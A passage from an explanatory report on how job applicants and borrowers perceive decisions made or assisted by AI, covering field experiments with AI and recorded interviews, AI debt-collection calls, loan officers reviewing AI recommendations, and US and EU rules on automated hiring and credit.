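a + qh − q(1 − h) = a + q(2h − 1)

A reviewer who always defers to the software leaves its accuracy unchanged. One who reverses some decisions improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals correct mistakes. If the software is right 80% of the time and the reviewer reverses one decision in ten at random, only a fifth of the reversals correct a mistake, and accuracy falls to 74%. As the software improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder for a reviewer to find.

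Newer evidence from hiring also suggests that human review may not correct an AI's biases. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers at the University of Washington studied how an AI's biases affected the people who reviewed its recommendations. Lead author Kyra Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The 90% figure in Norton's (2026) *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* may come from the same research. HRD also mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject anyone without human review, so many rejected applicants may be relying on this kind of check.

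Reviewers who overrule software are not necessarily fairer than the software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite Green and Chen's 2019 study of pretrial release decisions, in which people were more likely to depart from the algorithm's recommendation in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants and favoured white ones.

Software that carries out several steps makes the reviewer's job even harder. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment, describe programs that search for candidates, compare them and help carry out the next steps. They warn that a score for the final output can hide failures in earlier steps. A recruiter who sees only the finished shortlist has the same problem, because the list leaves out anyone the program failed to find.

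But people and software can sometimes do better together. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares lists of candidates from a real recruitment platform, made by recruiters searching a CV database, by AI matching, or by both. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, the recruiters' lists were fairer to men and women than the AI's, and the combined lists were the fairest. The recruiters did best when they worked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. Adding people the AI had missed is a more active task than approving its rejections.

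An employer that wants human review to do more than reassure applicants has to pay for the recruiter's time. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that their highest-rated procedure saves no human labour, because the official still analyses every case. If the warehouse company only has a recruiter approve the program's list of rejections, it can truthfully tell the applicant that a person reviewed the decision, even if nobody opened her CV.

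## What do job applicants do when software interviews or screens them?

Most participants in the studies described so far were judging an imagined decision or one made about somebody else. Real job applicants can also act on their opinions by ignoring an invitation from software, hanging up on it or asking for a person instead. Some put up with far more than we would expect from polls, and others drop out at rates that no poll predicted.

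### What people tell pollsters

In December 2022, 66% of 11,004 Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center did not want AI to help make hiring decisions (Crouse, 2023, *66% of Americans Would Not Want AI to Help Make Hiring Decisions*). ChatGPT had been released only weeks earlier, so few of them could have had much experience with a capable chatbot. Americans have not warmed to AI in general since then. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

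TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (August 2026) reports a YouGov poll in Britain in which 64% rejected the use of AI to filter applications. In the same poll, 70% preferred a face-to-face interview to a video call, so part of the objection may be to remoteness rather than software.

Far fewer people say they would withdraw. Careerminds UK, a careers firm, asked 1,000 British full-time workers about a first interview run by AI. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026), 11.2% would definitely or probably withdraw, 30.9% would continue without hesitation, and most of the others would continue uncomfortably or decide according to the job and salary. I would treat these figures as rough because they come from a commercial poll of people who already had jobs. In Wang and colleagues' choice experiment, job seekers' intention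 to withdraw averaged 2.52 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

### Seventy thousand applications for call-centre jobs

The largest test of software as an interviewer took place in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned each eligible applicant to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two.

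The AI, called Anna, interviewed applicants by telephone. It followed the same guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. At the start of the call, it said that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Recruiters decided every case, using the interview and a standardised test of language and reasoning. The experiment therefore measures reactions to software that collects information but does not make the decision.

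| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |
| Accepted the offer, if they got one | 92.14% | 93.64% |
| Would recommend the firm (1–10) | 8.97 | 8.84 |
| Reported gender discrimination | 3.30% | 5.98% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, although 61% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own. According to Zhao and Wei, a later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), found 12% more offers and 18% more people starting work and staying for at least a month. Its abstract also reports that people hired after an AI interview were no less productive.

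Applicants did not seem to think worse of the firm for using AI. They accepted offers about as often as applicants interviewed by people, and the small gap in the table could be due to chance. In a survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair. They found the AI interviews less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination in them.

Only 14% of the applicants invited to the firm's survey completed it, and those who resented the AI may have been less willing to respond. The gap in reported discrimination is also based on only 62 people in one group and 22 in the other. To check whether applicants were flattering the firm to improve their chances, the researchers sent some invitations before the hiring decision and others after it. The answers did not differ.

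Applicants' behaviour during the interviews was less favourable to the AI. The researchers used a language model to sort the transcripts into types. In 5% of the AI's interviews, the applicant said that they did not want to talk to an AI, and in another 7% the AI broke down. The 5% excludes anyone who disliked the AI but did not say so. Applicants were unresponsive or distracted in 12% of the AI's interviews and 7% of the recruiters', and unavailable to talk in 14% of the AI's and 9% of the recruiters'. Some of these people may have been avoiding the AI, though others may have answered the phone at a bad moment.

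Despite all this, the AI group got more offers. The offer rates in the table include everyone assigned to each interviewer, even people who hung up. One reason may be that the AI let more applicants finish the interview. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI did so in about 7%. The typical AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the typical recruiter. Gilliland's rules for fair hiring include a real opportunity to perform, and the software did better than the recruiters on that rule.

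Another possible reason is that recruiters judged the two kinds of interview differently. They knew which applicants had talked to the AI, gave them slightly higher interview scores (2.01 out of 3, against 1.90), and relied more on the language test when deciding about them.

In August 2025, after the experiment, Jabarian became PSG's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory post, and renewed a research partnership with the firm for five years. The researchers had registered the study in advance, and they report that PSG had no role in the analysis. An independent team should still repeat the experiment at another company.

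### Choosing the AI

Among the applicants who could choose their interviewer and did so, 78% chose the AI. The share was 82% among people who had applied online and 69% among those who had come to a recruitment centre, where they could talk to a recruiter.

The procedure may have favoured the AI slightly. If people did not choose an interviewer in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which they wanted. Anyone who asked for a recruiter at that point had to turn down an AI interview that was ready to start. The preference for AI was still broad. In the survey, even applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work had chosen the AI interviewer 65% of the time.

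Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, lists three reasons the researchers suggest for choosing the AI: applicants may think it is more objective, like a standardised interview, or find it convenient. The experiment did not test these against one another. Convenience has some support, because the AI could interview people at any hour. Among online applicants who went on to start a job, the typical wait for a first interview was about eight hours with the AI and twelve with a recruiter. But recruiters then took longer to review the AI's interviews, so the whole process typically lasted 22 days instead of 19.

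Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the standardised test than those who chose a recruiter (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language, and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for reasoning). This seems to contradict Liu and Häubl's finding that strong applicants lean towards algorithms, but their participants were choosing who would judge them, while a recruiter judged all of PSG's applicants. Applicants with weak English might feel less embarrassed about making mistakes in front of software.

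The choice could count against such applicants later. In a follow-up project, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the data to model what happens when employers treat the choice of interviewer as evidence of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that employers then hire more accurately and strong applicants gain, but weak applicants do worse than if their interviewer had been assigned at random. An opt-out, which Wang's job seekers valued, could hurt some of the people who use it unless employers ignore that choice.

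### Answering questions to a recording

American applicants were much less cooperative in an experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. In spring 2024 the researchers advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators on behalf of an organisation, and 3,296 people applied. Everyone received an email with the news that they had passed the first stage. What they had to do next depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

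- No interview (667 people): click a link to confirm that they were still interested.
- Live interview (94 people): book a time on Zoom with a human interviewer, who read out five set questions.
- Recorded interview (2,535 people): answer the same kind of questions alone on an interview platform, with a minute to practise and up to two minutes for each answer.

In the first group, 85% clicked the link. In the second, 68% turned up to the live interview, and in the third, only 40% completed the recording. The live group was small, so its figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, but even 59% would be well above 40%. The comparison with the first group is less informative because clicking a link takes little effort.

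The strongest applicants left at about the same rate as everyone else, so the employer lost strong candidates as well as weak ones. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed the recording. Women were as likely as men to click the link but 5.1 percentage points less likely to finish the recording. Reminders made no difference to completion, so forgetfulness was probably not the main reason people didn't finish.

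Whether software or people would evaluate the answers seems to have made little difference. The researchers told half of the recorded group that AI would evaluate their answers and the other half that the hiring team would. Completion was three percentage points lower in the AI half, a difference that chance could explain. With about 1,270 people in each half, the margin of error is nearly four points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of seven points to a gain of one. Video lowered completion by six points compared with audio. Even among people who only had to record their voices for a human evaluator, just 44% finished.

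Of these field experiments, this one is closest to the vignettes, because it varied who would judge real applicants while they were deciding whether to go on. The applicants may have slightly minded being judged by software, as the vignettes would lead us to expect, but they minded much more that nobody was there when they spoke.

### Why a recording puts people off

Avery and colleagues then tried to find out why. They recruited 606 Americans with suitable skills who said they would apply for one of the advertised jobs, and showed each an invitation to either a recorded video interview or a live one. Those shown the recorded interview rated their likelihood of completing it at 8.01 out of 10, compared with 8.77 for those shown the live one.

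People rated the recorded interview less fair than the live one, at 6.64 out of 10 against 7.84. They also guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to the recorded interview, compared with 21% for the live one. A recorded interview costs the employer almost nothing, so an invitation to one is weaker evidence that the employer is interested. The type of interview made no reliable difference to the pay, working conditions or effort people expected.

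The researchers' statistical model shows roughly how much each belief contributed. In the model, each extra point of fairness raised the likelihood of completion by 0.38 points, and each extra percentage point of applicants invited lowered it by 0.011. Multiplying these by the gaps between the two invitations gives

fairness: 0.38 × 1.20 ≈ 0.46

share invited: 0.011 × 14 ≈ 0.15

The gap in likelihood was 0.76, so perceived fairness accounts for about 60% of it and expected competition for about 20%. The estimate for competition is more trustworthy because the researchers also tested it directly. The likelihood of completing the interview was 6.49 among people told that the employer had invited 75% of applicants, and 8.48 among people told it had invited 3%. The researchers did not randomise perceived fairness, so people who disliked recorded interviews for some other reason may also have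 rated them unfair.

### A conversation that most applicants skipped

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; first known as *Better Together*) found that an AI that holds a conversation does not always keep most applicants. Conversation therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the difference between the applicants in the Philippines, who got replies, and those in Avery's recorded group, who did not. The experiment studied an interviewing system from micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. The system talks to candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and sets a short coding task for technical jobs.

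The researchers advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. Only 1,108 (26%) completed it. In a second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior engineering job. The researchers invited a random group of them to the interview, and about a quarter completed it.

Aka's team think that dropping out depended mostly on how much people wanted a new job. Education, experience, gender and the quality of the CV together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of those who had skipped the interview showed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had taken it and failed. This difference fits the team's explanation, but people who keep their LinkedIn profiles up to date might also be more likely to finish long interviews. The experiment had no comparison group that spoke to a person for half an hour at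 the same stage, so it cannot show how many applicants left because the interviewer was an AI.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Jabarian and Henkel | Avery and colleagues | Aka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Call centres, Philippines | Technology, United States | Junior technology |
| Format | Phone conversation with an AI | Recorded answers | Conversation with an AI, plus coding |
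| Typical length | About 10 minutes | Five answers of up to 2 minutes | 30–40 minutes |
| Reaction | 5% of interviews ended over the AI | 40% completed | About 25% completed |

The percentages in the last row aren't directly comparable, because Avery and Aka counted everyone they invited, while the 5% covers only people who had already started talking to the AI. Still, applicants in the Philippines clearly accepted the AI more readily, since most of those given a choice preferred it.

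Avery's team describe the decision with a simple inequality. A person completes an interview if

pV − c ≥ u

where p is the chance of getting the job, V is what the job is worth to them, c is the cost of the interview, including any sense of unfairness, and u is the value of their other options. A poll about AI in hiring measures at most part of c. Someone can dislike AI interviews intensely and still sit through one because the job matters and the chances are good.

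Circumstances in the Philippines probably favoured the AI interview. PSG interviews nearly everyone who applies, so an AI interview did not suggest poor odds. About one applicant in eleven got an offer, and call-centre work there pays better than many alternatives. The interview took ten minutes on the phone, at a time that suited the applicant. In Aka's second experiment, by contrast, one advertised job drew 34,493 applicants, and each person invited had to spend half an hour or more for a very small chance of getting the job. Many of them would probably have turned down a half-hour interview with a human recruiter too.

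Applicants may also have preferred the AI because they expected little of recruiters. PSG's recruiters cut many interviews short, and 30% of the written comments about their interviews were negative, compared with 14% for the AI's. A hurried recruiter may be enough to make applicants prefer software, as a prejudiced recruiter was in earlier experiments.

Convenience alone does not explain the pattern, because Avery's recorded interview was the easiest to fit into a day, yet far more applicants dropped out of it than out of the live one. An appointment may help because another person expects applicants at a set time, whereas they can put off a recording until they lose interest in the job.

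These experiments cannot separate the explanations, because the country, type of job, length and format all changed together. A better test would randomly assign applicants for a single job to a recorded interview, a conversation with an AI or a conversation with a person, with the same questions and length. If as many applicants stayed in the AI interview as in the human one, they mainly want an interviewer who responds, but if as many dropped out as in the recorded one, they want a person.

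The three experiments also do not test what happens when software alone rejects people. Recruiters made the hiring decisions in the Philippines, and humans conducted the final interviews in Aka's experiments. According to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026), a survey of 2,832 job seekers by the hiring-software company Greenhouse found that candidates will accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules. PSG's applicants had human review and knew about it from the start of the call. Before the experiment began, though, PSG had used an algorithm to score online applications by how much detail they contained and had dropped those below a threshold, so the experiment did not study those applicants' reactions.

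### What applicants can demand

Applicants cannot object to software they do not know about, so laws on automated hiring often start with disclosure. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. If an employer uses software to score or rank candidates, an independent auditor must have checked it for sex and race bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The law covers only software whose output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, so a company can avoid it by having recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several. The job seekers Wang studied valued the bias audit, the law's main protection, less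 than any other feature.

European law comes closer to what they valued most. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect people. An employer that relies on one of the main exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, must still let the applicant get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. In procedural justice terms, these are rights to voice and appeal. The rule doesn't apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, and applicants can seldom tell whether someone did.

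The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it, assign a competent person to oversee it and, on request, explain its role in a decision that significantly harms someone. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on software that infers emotions at work has applied since February 2025, and the Commission interprets it as covering job interviews.

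In the United States, a major test of who is responsible for biased hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and every employer had turned him down, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent and could itself be liable. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

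Neither ruling settled whether the software was biased. A victory for Mobley would help applicants who can show discrimination, but it would not give the warehouse applicant a right to explain the gap in her CV, because federal employment law does not generally entitle rejected applicants to a reason or a hearing.

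## What do borrowers make of lending decisions by software?

Lenders have used numbers to judge applicants for much longer than employers have. A lender collects facts such as income, debts and missed payments from the application form and a credit agency. A statistical model compares these facts with the records of past borrowers and estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Many lenders turn the estimate into a score, with higher numbers for safer borrowers, and refuse anyone below a cut-off.

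The cut-off depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose. Suppose it earns interest r on each pound it lends to someone who repays, and loses a share m of each pound it lends to someone who doesn't. If p is the chance of default, the lender expects to make (1 − p)r − pm per pound, which is a profit only if

p < r / (r + m)

If a lender earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses 60% on a default, it breaks even when the chance of default is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. It would therefore refuse an applicant with a 15% chance of default, although 85 out of 100 such applicants would repay. The refusal may be sound business even if she is right that she would have repaid.

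Lenders used credit scoring long before machine learning. The American firm Fair, Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, and *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites a federal bank regulator's 1997 guidance on examining scoring models. Success is also easier to define in lending than in hiring, since a borrower either repays or doesn't, while managers can disagree about who is a good employee. And a lender can usually approve everyone who qualifies, so approving one applicant doesn't mean rejecting another.

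We might expect less resistance to software in lending, because predicting repayment resembles the tasks that Lee called mechanical, and someone who applies for a credit card online may never have expected to meet a loan officer.

### The same assessment from an analyst and a model

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people considered credit assessments less fair and trustworthy when told they came from a statistical model rather than a credit analyst. They showed each of 179 American participants ten loan applicants, described using a German data set of real borrowers, with an assessment of how likely each applicant was to repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the assessments, and others that a statistical model had. Participants guessed whether each assessment was right and then learned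 whether the applicant had repaid.

Lee's readers had to guess how competent the manager and the algorithm were. Mok's participants saw that the analyst and the model had identical records, each with six correct assessments and four wrong predictions that a reliable borrower would default. Participants still rated the model's assessments less fair (d = 0.33), a slightly bigger gap than the average in Moritz's meta-analysis of decisions at work. They also found the model harder to understand (d = 0.41), although neither assessor explained anything, and were less keen for their own bank to use it (d = 0.53).

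Participants rated the analyst and the model about equally until the first mistake, so they did not start out convinced that software is unfair. Their ratings diverged after that, and they seem to have forgiven the analyst's mistakes more easily.

Mok's team also varied who the mistakes affected. Half the participants saw two men and two women wrongly marked as bad risks, and the other half saw four women and no men. After the first mistake, ratings of fairness fell further for the model than for the analyst if the assessor was biased (d = 0.43), but there was no reliable difference if the assessor was unbiased. Mok and colleagues conclude that people judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same biased mistake.

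That conclusion needs a larger experiment. Each of the four versions had only about 45 participants, so the margin of error for comparing two of them is roughly 0.4. A gap that is reliable in one half of the sample and unreliable in the other may be the same size in both. A single mistake about a woman is also little evidence of sexism, and participants could see the full pattern only later.

By the end, participants rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model. One participant wrote of the biased analyst, "I think he/she was very fair." Among the written comments that the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model mentioned unfairness (only eight people), compared with 9% of those about the analyst (only four).

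Bigman's experiments seem to contradict this, since people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. But Bigman told participants about the discrimination, while Mok's had to notice it, and they may have looked less hard for prejudice in an analyst with an ordinary job title. People can also be less angry at a program than at a person and still think the program's assessments less fair.

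### Which facts may a bank use?

People can also object to the data behind a decision, whoever makes it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* reports an experiment that this British organisation ran in 2019 for a government advisory body. Two participants played bank executives. One earned £5 after choosing Bank A, which looked at salary, employment and debt. The other earned £6.50 after choosing Bank B, which used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information. A third participant, the spectator, could then move money between the two.

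The researchers recruited 1,828 spectators and carried out the decisions of one in five. Moving money cost spectators nothing, so their choices measure disapproval but not whether they would pay to act on it. Some spectators read only the basic description of Bank B, while others also read that its data might lead it to offer different amounts of credit to different groups.

| Who might get different credit from Bank B | Average moved from B to A | Spectators who moved more than 75p |
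|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned | 28p | 17.5% |
| Men and women | 62p | 31.8% |
| People of different ethnicities | 63p | 33.5% |
| People with more or less social media presence | 76p | 33.8% |

Moving 75p left each executive with £5.75, so even the harshest average penalty only equalised their pay. About a third of the spectators who read a warning went further, though. The Behavioural Insights Team takes the 17.5% in the first row as a sign that people dislike algorithmic lending. But 28.5% of the same group moved money towards Bank B, which was already ahead, so opinion about the technology looks divided.

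The warnings about data had a clearer effect, adding 35p to 45p to the average transfer. That was about a third of what spectators added when they imagined that Bank B was avoiding tax. Spectators then had to suppose that Bank B's predictions were more accurate than Bank A's. Those who had read no warning now moved almost nothing on average, while those who had read one still moved 44p to 49p. Spectators seem more willing to accept software for the sake of accuracy than to accept the use of facts linked to sex or ethnicity. Neither bank was described as having a human officer, so spectators might have disapproved just as much of an officer who considered applicants' postcodes.

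### How late payers respond to an AI

The best evidence on real borrowers concerns people who have fallen behind on a loan. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of a Chinese online lender's phone calls to late payers. Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of its newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). An AI called half of these borrowers until people took over on the sixth day, while people called the other half throughout.

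By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. The gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but hardly narrowed over the next eleven months. Borrowers the AI had called were also one to two points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments. By contrast, the effect of a first call from an inexperienced person faded within days.

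Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI than on human callers in the first ten seconds. But on the first call they answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did were less likely to keep the promise. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The AI was also worse at conversation, with calls 31 seconds shorter on average, and it dates from around 2021, well before current voice systems.

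Choi's team did not ask borrowers for their opinions, and borrowers may pay less without feeling unfairly treated. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) did ask about fairness, but in an imagined call. Their 3,514 participants from several European countries read a conversation in which a debtor agreed with either a human or an AI assistant to pay an overdue bill in instalments.

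| Average rating (1–5) | Human assistant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| The information was trustworthy | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| The assistant showed empathy | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| The debtor felt judged | 2.40 | 2.09 |

The difference in fairness is tiny (d of about 0.12). The largest difference is that participants felt less judged by the AI (d of about 0.32), which somewhat supports the idea that people prefer software when they have something embarrassing to admit. Every call ended in an agreement, which probably made both assistants look good. Participants did not need to have been in debt. Two of the three researchers work for a debt collection company, which has an interest in the result.

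Feeling less judged may also partly explain why late payers in China repaid less when the caller was an AI. A caller whose opinion matters to the borrower can cause more shame and collect more money. A lender and a borrower might therefore want different callers, even if the borrower thinks both are fair.

### Half an hour with a loan officer

A lender can also involve people before it decides. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, and software made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back. Regulators had capped its interest rates (r in the formula above) at 24%, so it could no longer charge its riskiest customers enough to cover the risk. It also wanted new customers whose records contained less information.

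Under the new system, the AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the decision and must write down the reasons. This involves a human much more than the occasional checks that made no difference to perceived fairness in Yurrita's loan scenario.

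Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the profit they would have expected if the company had followed the AI. The officers' decisions earned more on average. Officers added more value when their notes recorded information that was hard to supply to the AI, such as whether the family would help with repayments, or the reason for a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. If the warehouse applicant started a business during her eighteen months without a wage, she could explain that to an officer.

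The gain was small, however, at 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points of the amount lent (3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation of about six points). On a loan of 300,000 yuan, that is about 600 to 1,350 yuan. Officers added less value when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest hours. These losses were at least as large as the gains from better information. A conversation gives the applicant a voice, but it also exposes the decision to favouritism and fatigue, which Weber's rules and a fixed formula exclude.

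These results support the instrumental account of voice, because some of what borrowers said helped the lender decide. They cannot test the relational account, because the researchers measured profit and did not ask applicants whether they felt heard. The move from software alone to officers in 2023 would have been a good opportunity to ask them.

Who gets such a conversation may depend on software. *Out of Balance?* describes a lender to very small businesses whose guidelines use a risk score to recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting.

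Software can also affect borrowers without scoring them. Kiva, an American charity, lets members of the public lend small sums to people in 79 countries, and its software recommends borrowers to lenders. A borrower it seldom recommends may wait longer for her money, even though nobody has refused her. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops with nine Kiva employees to work out how the charity could monitor the fairness of these recommendations. The employees' concerns went beyond how evenly the software shared out loans, and the researchers sorted them into distributive, procedural and interactional justice. For Kiva, interactional justice includes whether borrowers' stories represent them fairly. No borrowers took part, so these are the employees' views of what borrowers deserve.

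### The missing evidence on refusals

We lack good evidence on how refused borrowers feel. No study described here randomly assigned real applicants to be refused by software or by a person and then asked them whether the refusal was fair. Chen's team analysed approved loans, and Choi's borrowers had all received credit. Refused applicants also tend to disappear from a lender's records, so those records don't show whether they try another bank, borrow from a relative or give up.

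Experiments give an approximate answer. In two experiments with 503 users of online financial services, Gonçalves, Breda Meira and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in FinTech decisions*, found that people were more satisfied with a refusal of a personal loan when it came from an AI than when it came from a credit analyst. The researchers attribute this to how well the AI and the analyst each fitted the role people expected them to play. The result goes a little further than Yalcin's finding that rejected applicants reacted about equally to software and to people, but it did not hold for every kind of credit.

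Researchers have studied drop-out less in lending than in hiring. In the experiments behind *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants played small-business owners who could repeatedly apply to an AI for a loan, pay to improve their qualifications, or stop applying. Participants in groups that the AI disadvantaged thought it less fair but were just as willing to continue. Lenders therefore can't infer from a steady flow of applications that borrowers are content.

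*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022) reports interviews with 29 people on low and middle incomes in India who had used instant-loan apps, chosen partly by whether the apps had approved their loans. Many felt so indebted to the apps for lending to them at all that they put up with harsh terms and blamed themselves when things went wrong. People with few other sources of credit may judge a lender mainly by whether it will lend to them.

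Public complaints come from people with more options. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple's credit card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator then examined about 400,000 applications to Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. In 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Outsiders could not easily check the finding. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reproduces the regulator's reply to a request for the applicants' data, in which the regulator said it could not find a record containing all of it.

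### What refused borrowers can demand

American borrowers have a right to know why they were refused credit, while American job applicants generally have no such right to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses applicants must give them its specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not accept failure to reach the qualifying score as a reason. In *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?*, Datta warned in 2017 that such explanations were becoming harder to get as AI took over from loan officers. The Act gives applicants no right to a hearing or a human review, though another law lets them dispute errors in their credit files.

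In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, changed Regulation B with effect from 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the new version removes the "effects test", which could make a neutral-looking rule unlawful if it put a protected group at a disadvantage. The Behavioural Insights Team's spectators disapproved of much the same kind of rule. NCLC, an organisation of American consumer lawyers, sees the change as an attack on the core protections of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither Cooley nor NCLC lists any change to the duty to give reasons. But according to the law firm Steptoe, another 2026 rule drops the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, which will make refusals harder to study.

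European borrowers have rights to voice and appeal too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which protects job applicants from decisions by software alone, also covers loans. It long had a gap, because a credit agency could say that it only supplied a score, and a lender could say that its own staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

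In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of a woman whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result, which is close to the sensitivity explanation that Binns's participants thought fairer than a comparison with another customer.

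A revised EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation, put their case and request a review whenever their assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could use software alone to decide on a contract even where a person could have made the decision.

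Borrowers benefit most from reasons they can act on. Apple tells some rejected applicants what they could do to qualify for its card. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) uses an economic model to explain why Apple does not tell everyone. In the model, a profit-maximising lender offers a way to qualify only to applicants with middling scores, because those with the lowest scores are unlikely to become profitable. The lender can also set requirements that leave some applicants worse off.

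Borrowers also need to be able to recognise a mistake. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, tested this in an online experiment on AI-assisted credit decisions. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that the best explanation depended on the kind of error. A list of the data the algorithm had used made it harder for participants to notice errors in the data, but easier to challenge a flaw in the algorithm's reasoning.

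## Does feeling fairly treated show that one was?

A rejected applicant does not know how the company scored anyone else, or whether the software would have given her the same score a day later. Her opinion of the procedure is therefore partly guesswork.

Computer scientists usually define fairness in ways that don't depend on people's opinions. Demographic parity requires software to select the same share of each group, such as men and women. Equalised odds requires it to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues that software can meet such definitions and still seem unjust, because people judge it by their own, often mistaken, idea of how it works. A procedure can also meet the definitions and still be a poor way to choose people. A lottery that gave one applicant in five a job would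 satisfy both, but it would not be a fair test of who can manage a warehouse shift.

### Better than it seems

Avery and colleagues, whose recorded interviews put off most applicants, also compared how software and recruiters scored the 1,019 completed interviews. The interview platform's AI read the transcripts and scored each answer from 0 to 5. Its makers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Four experienced recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and applied the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn.

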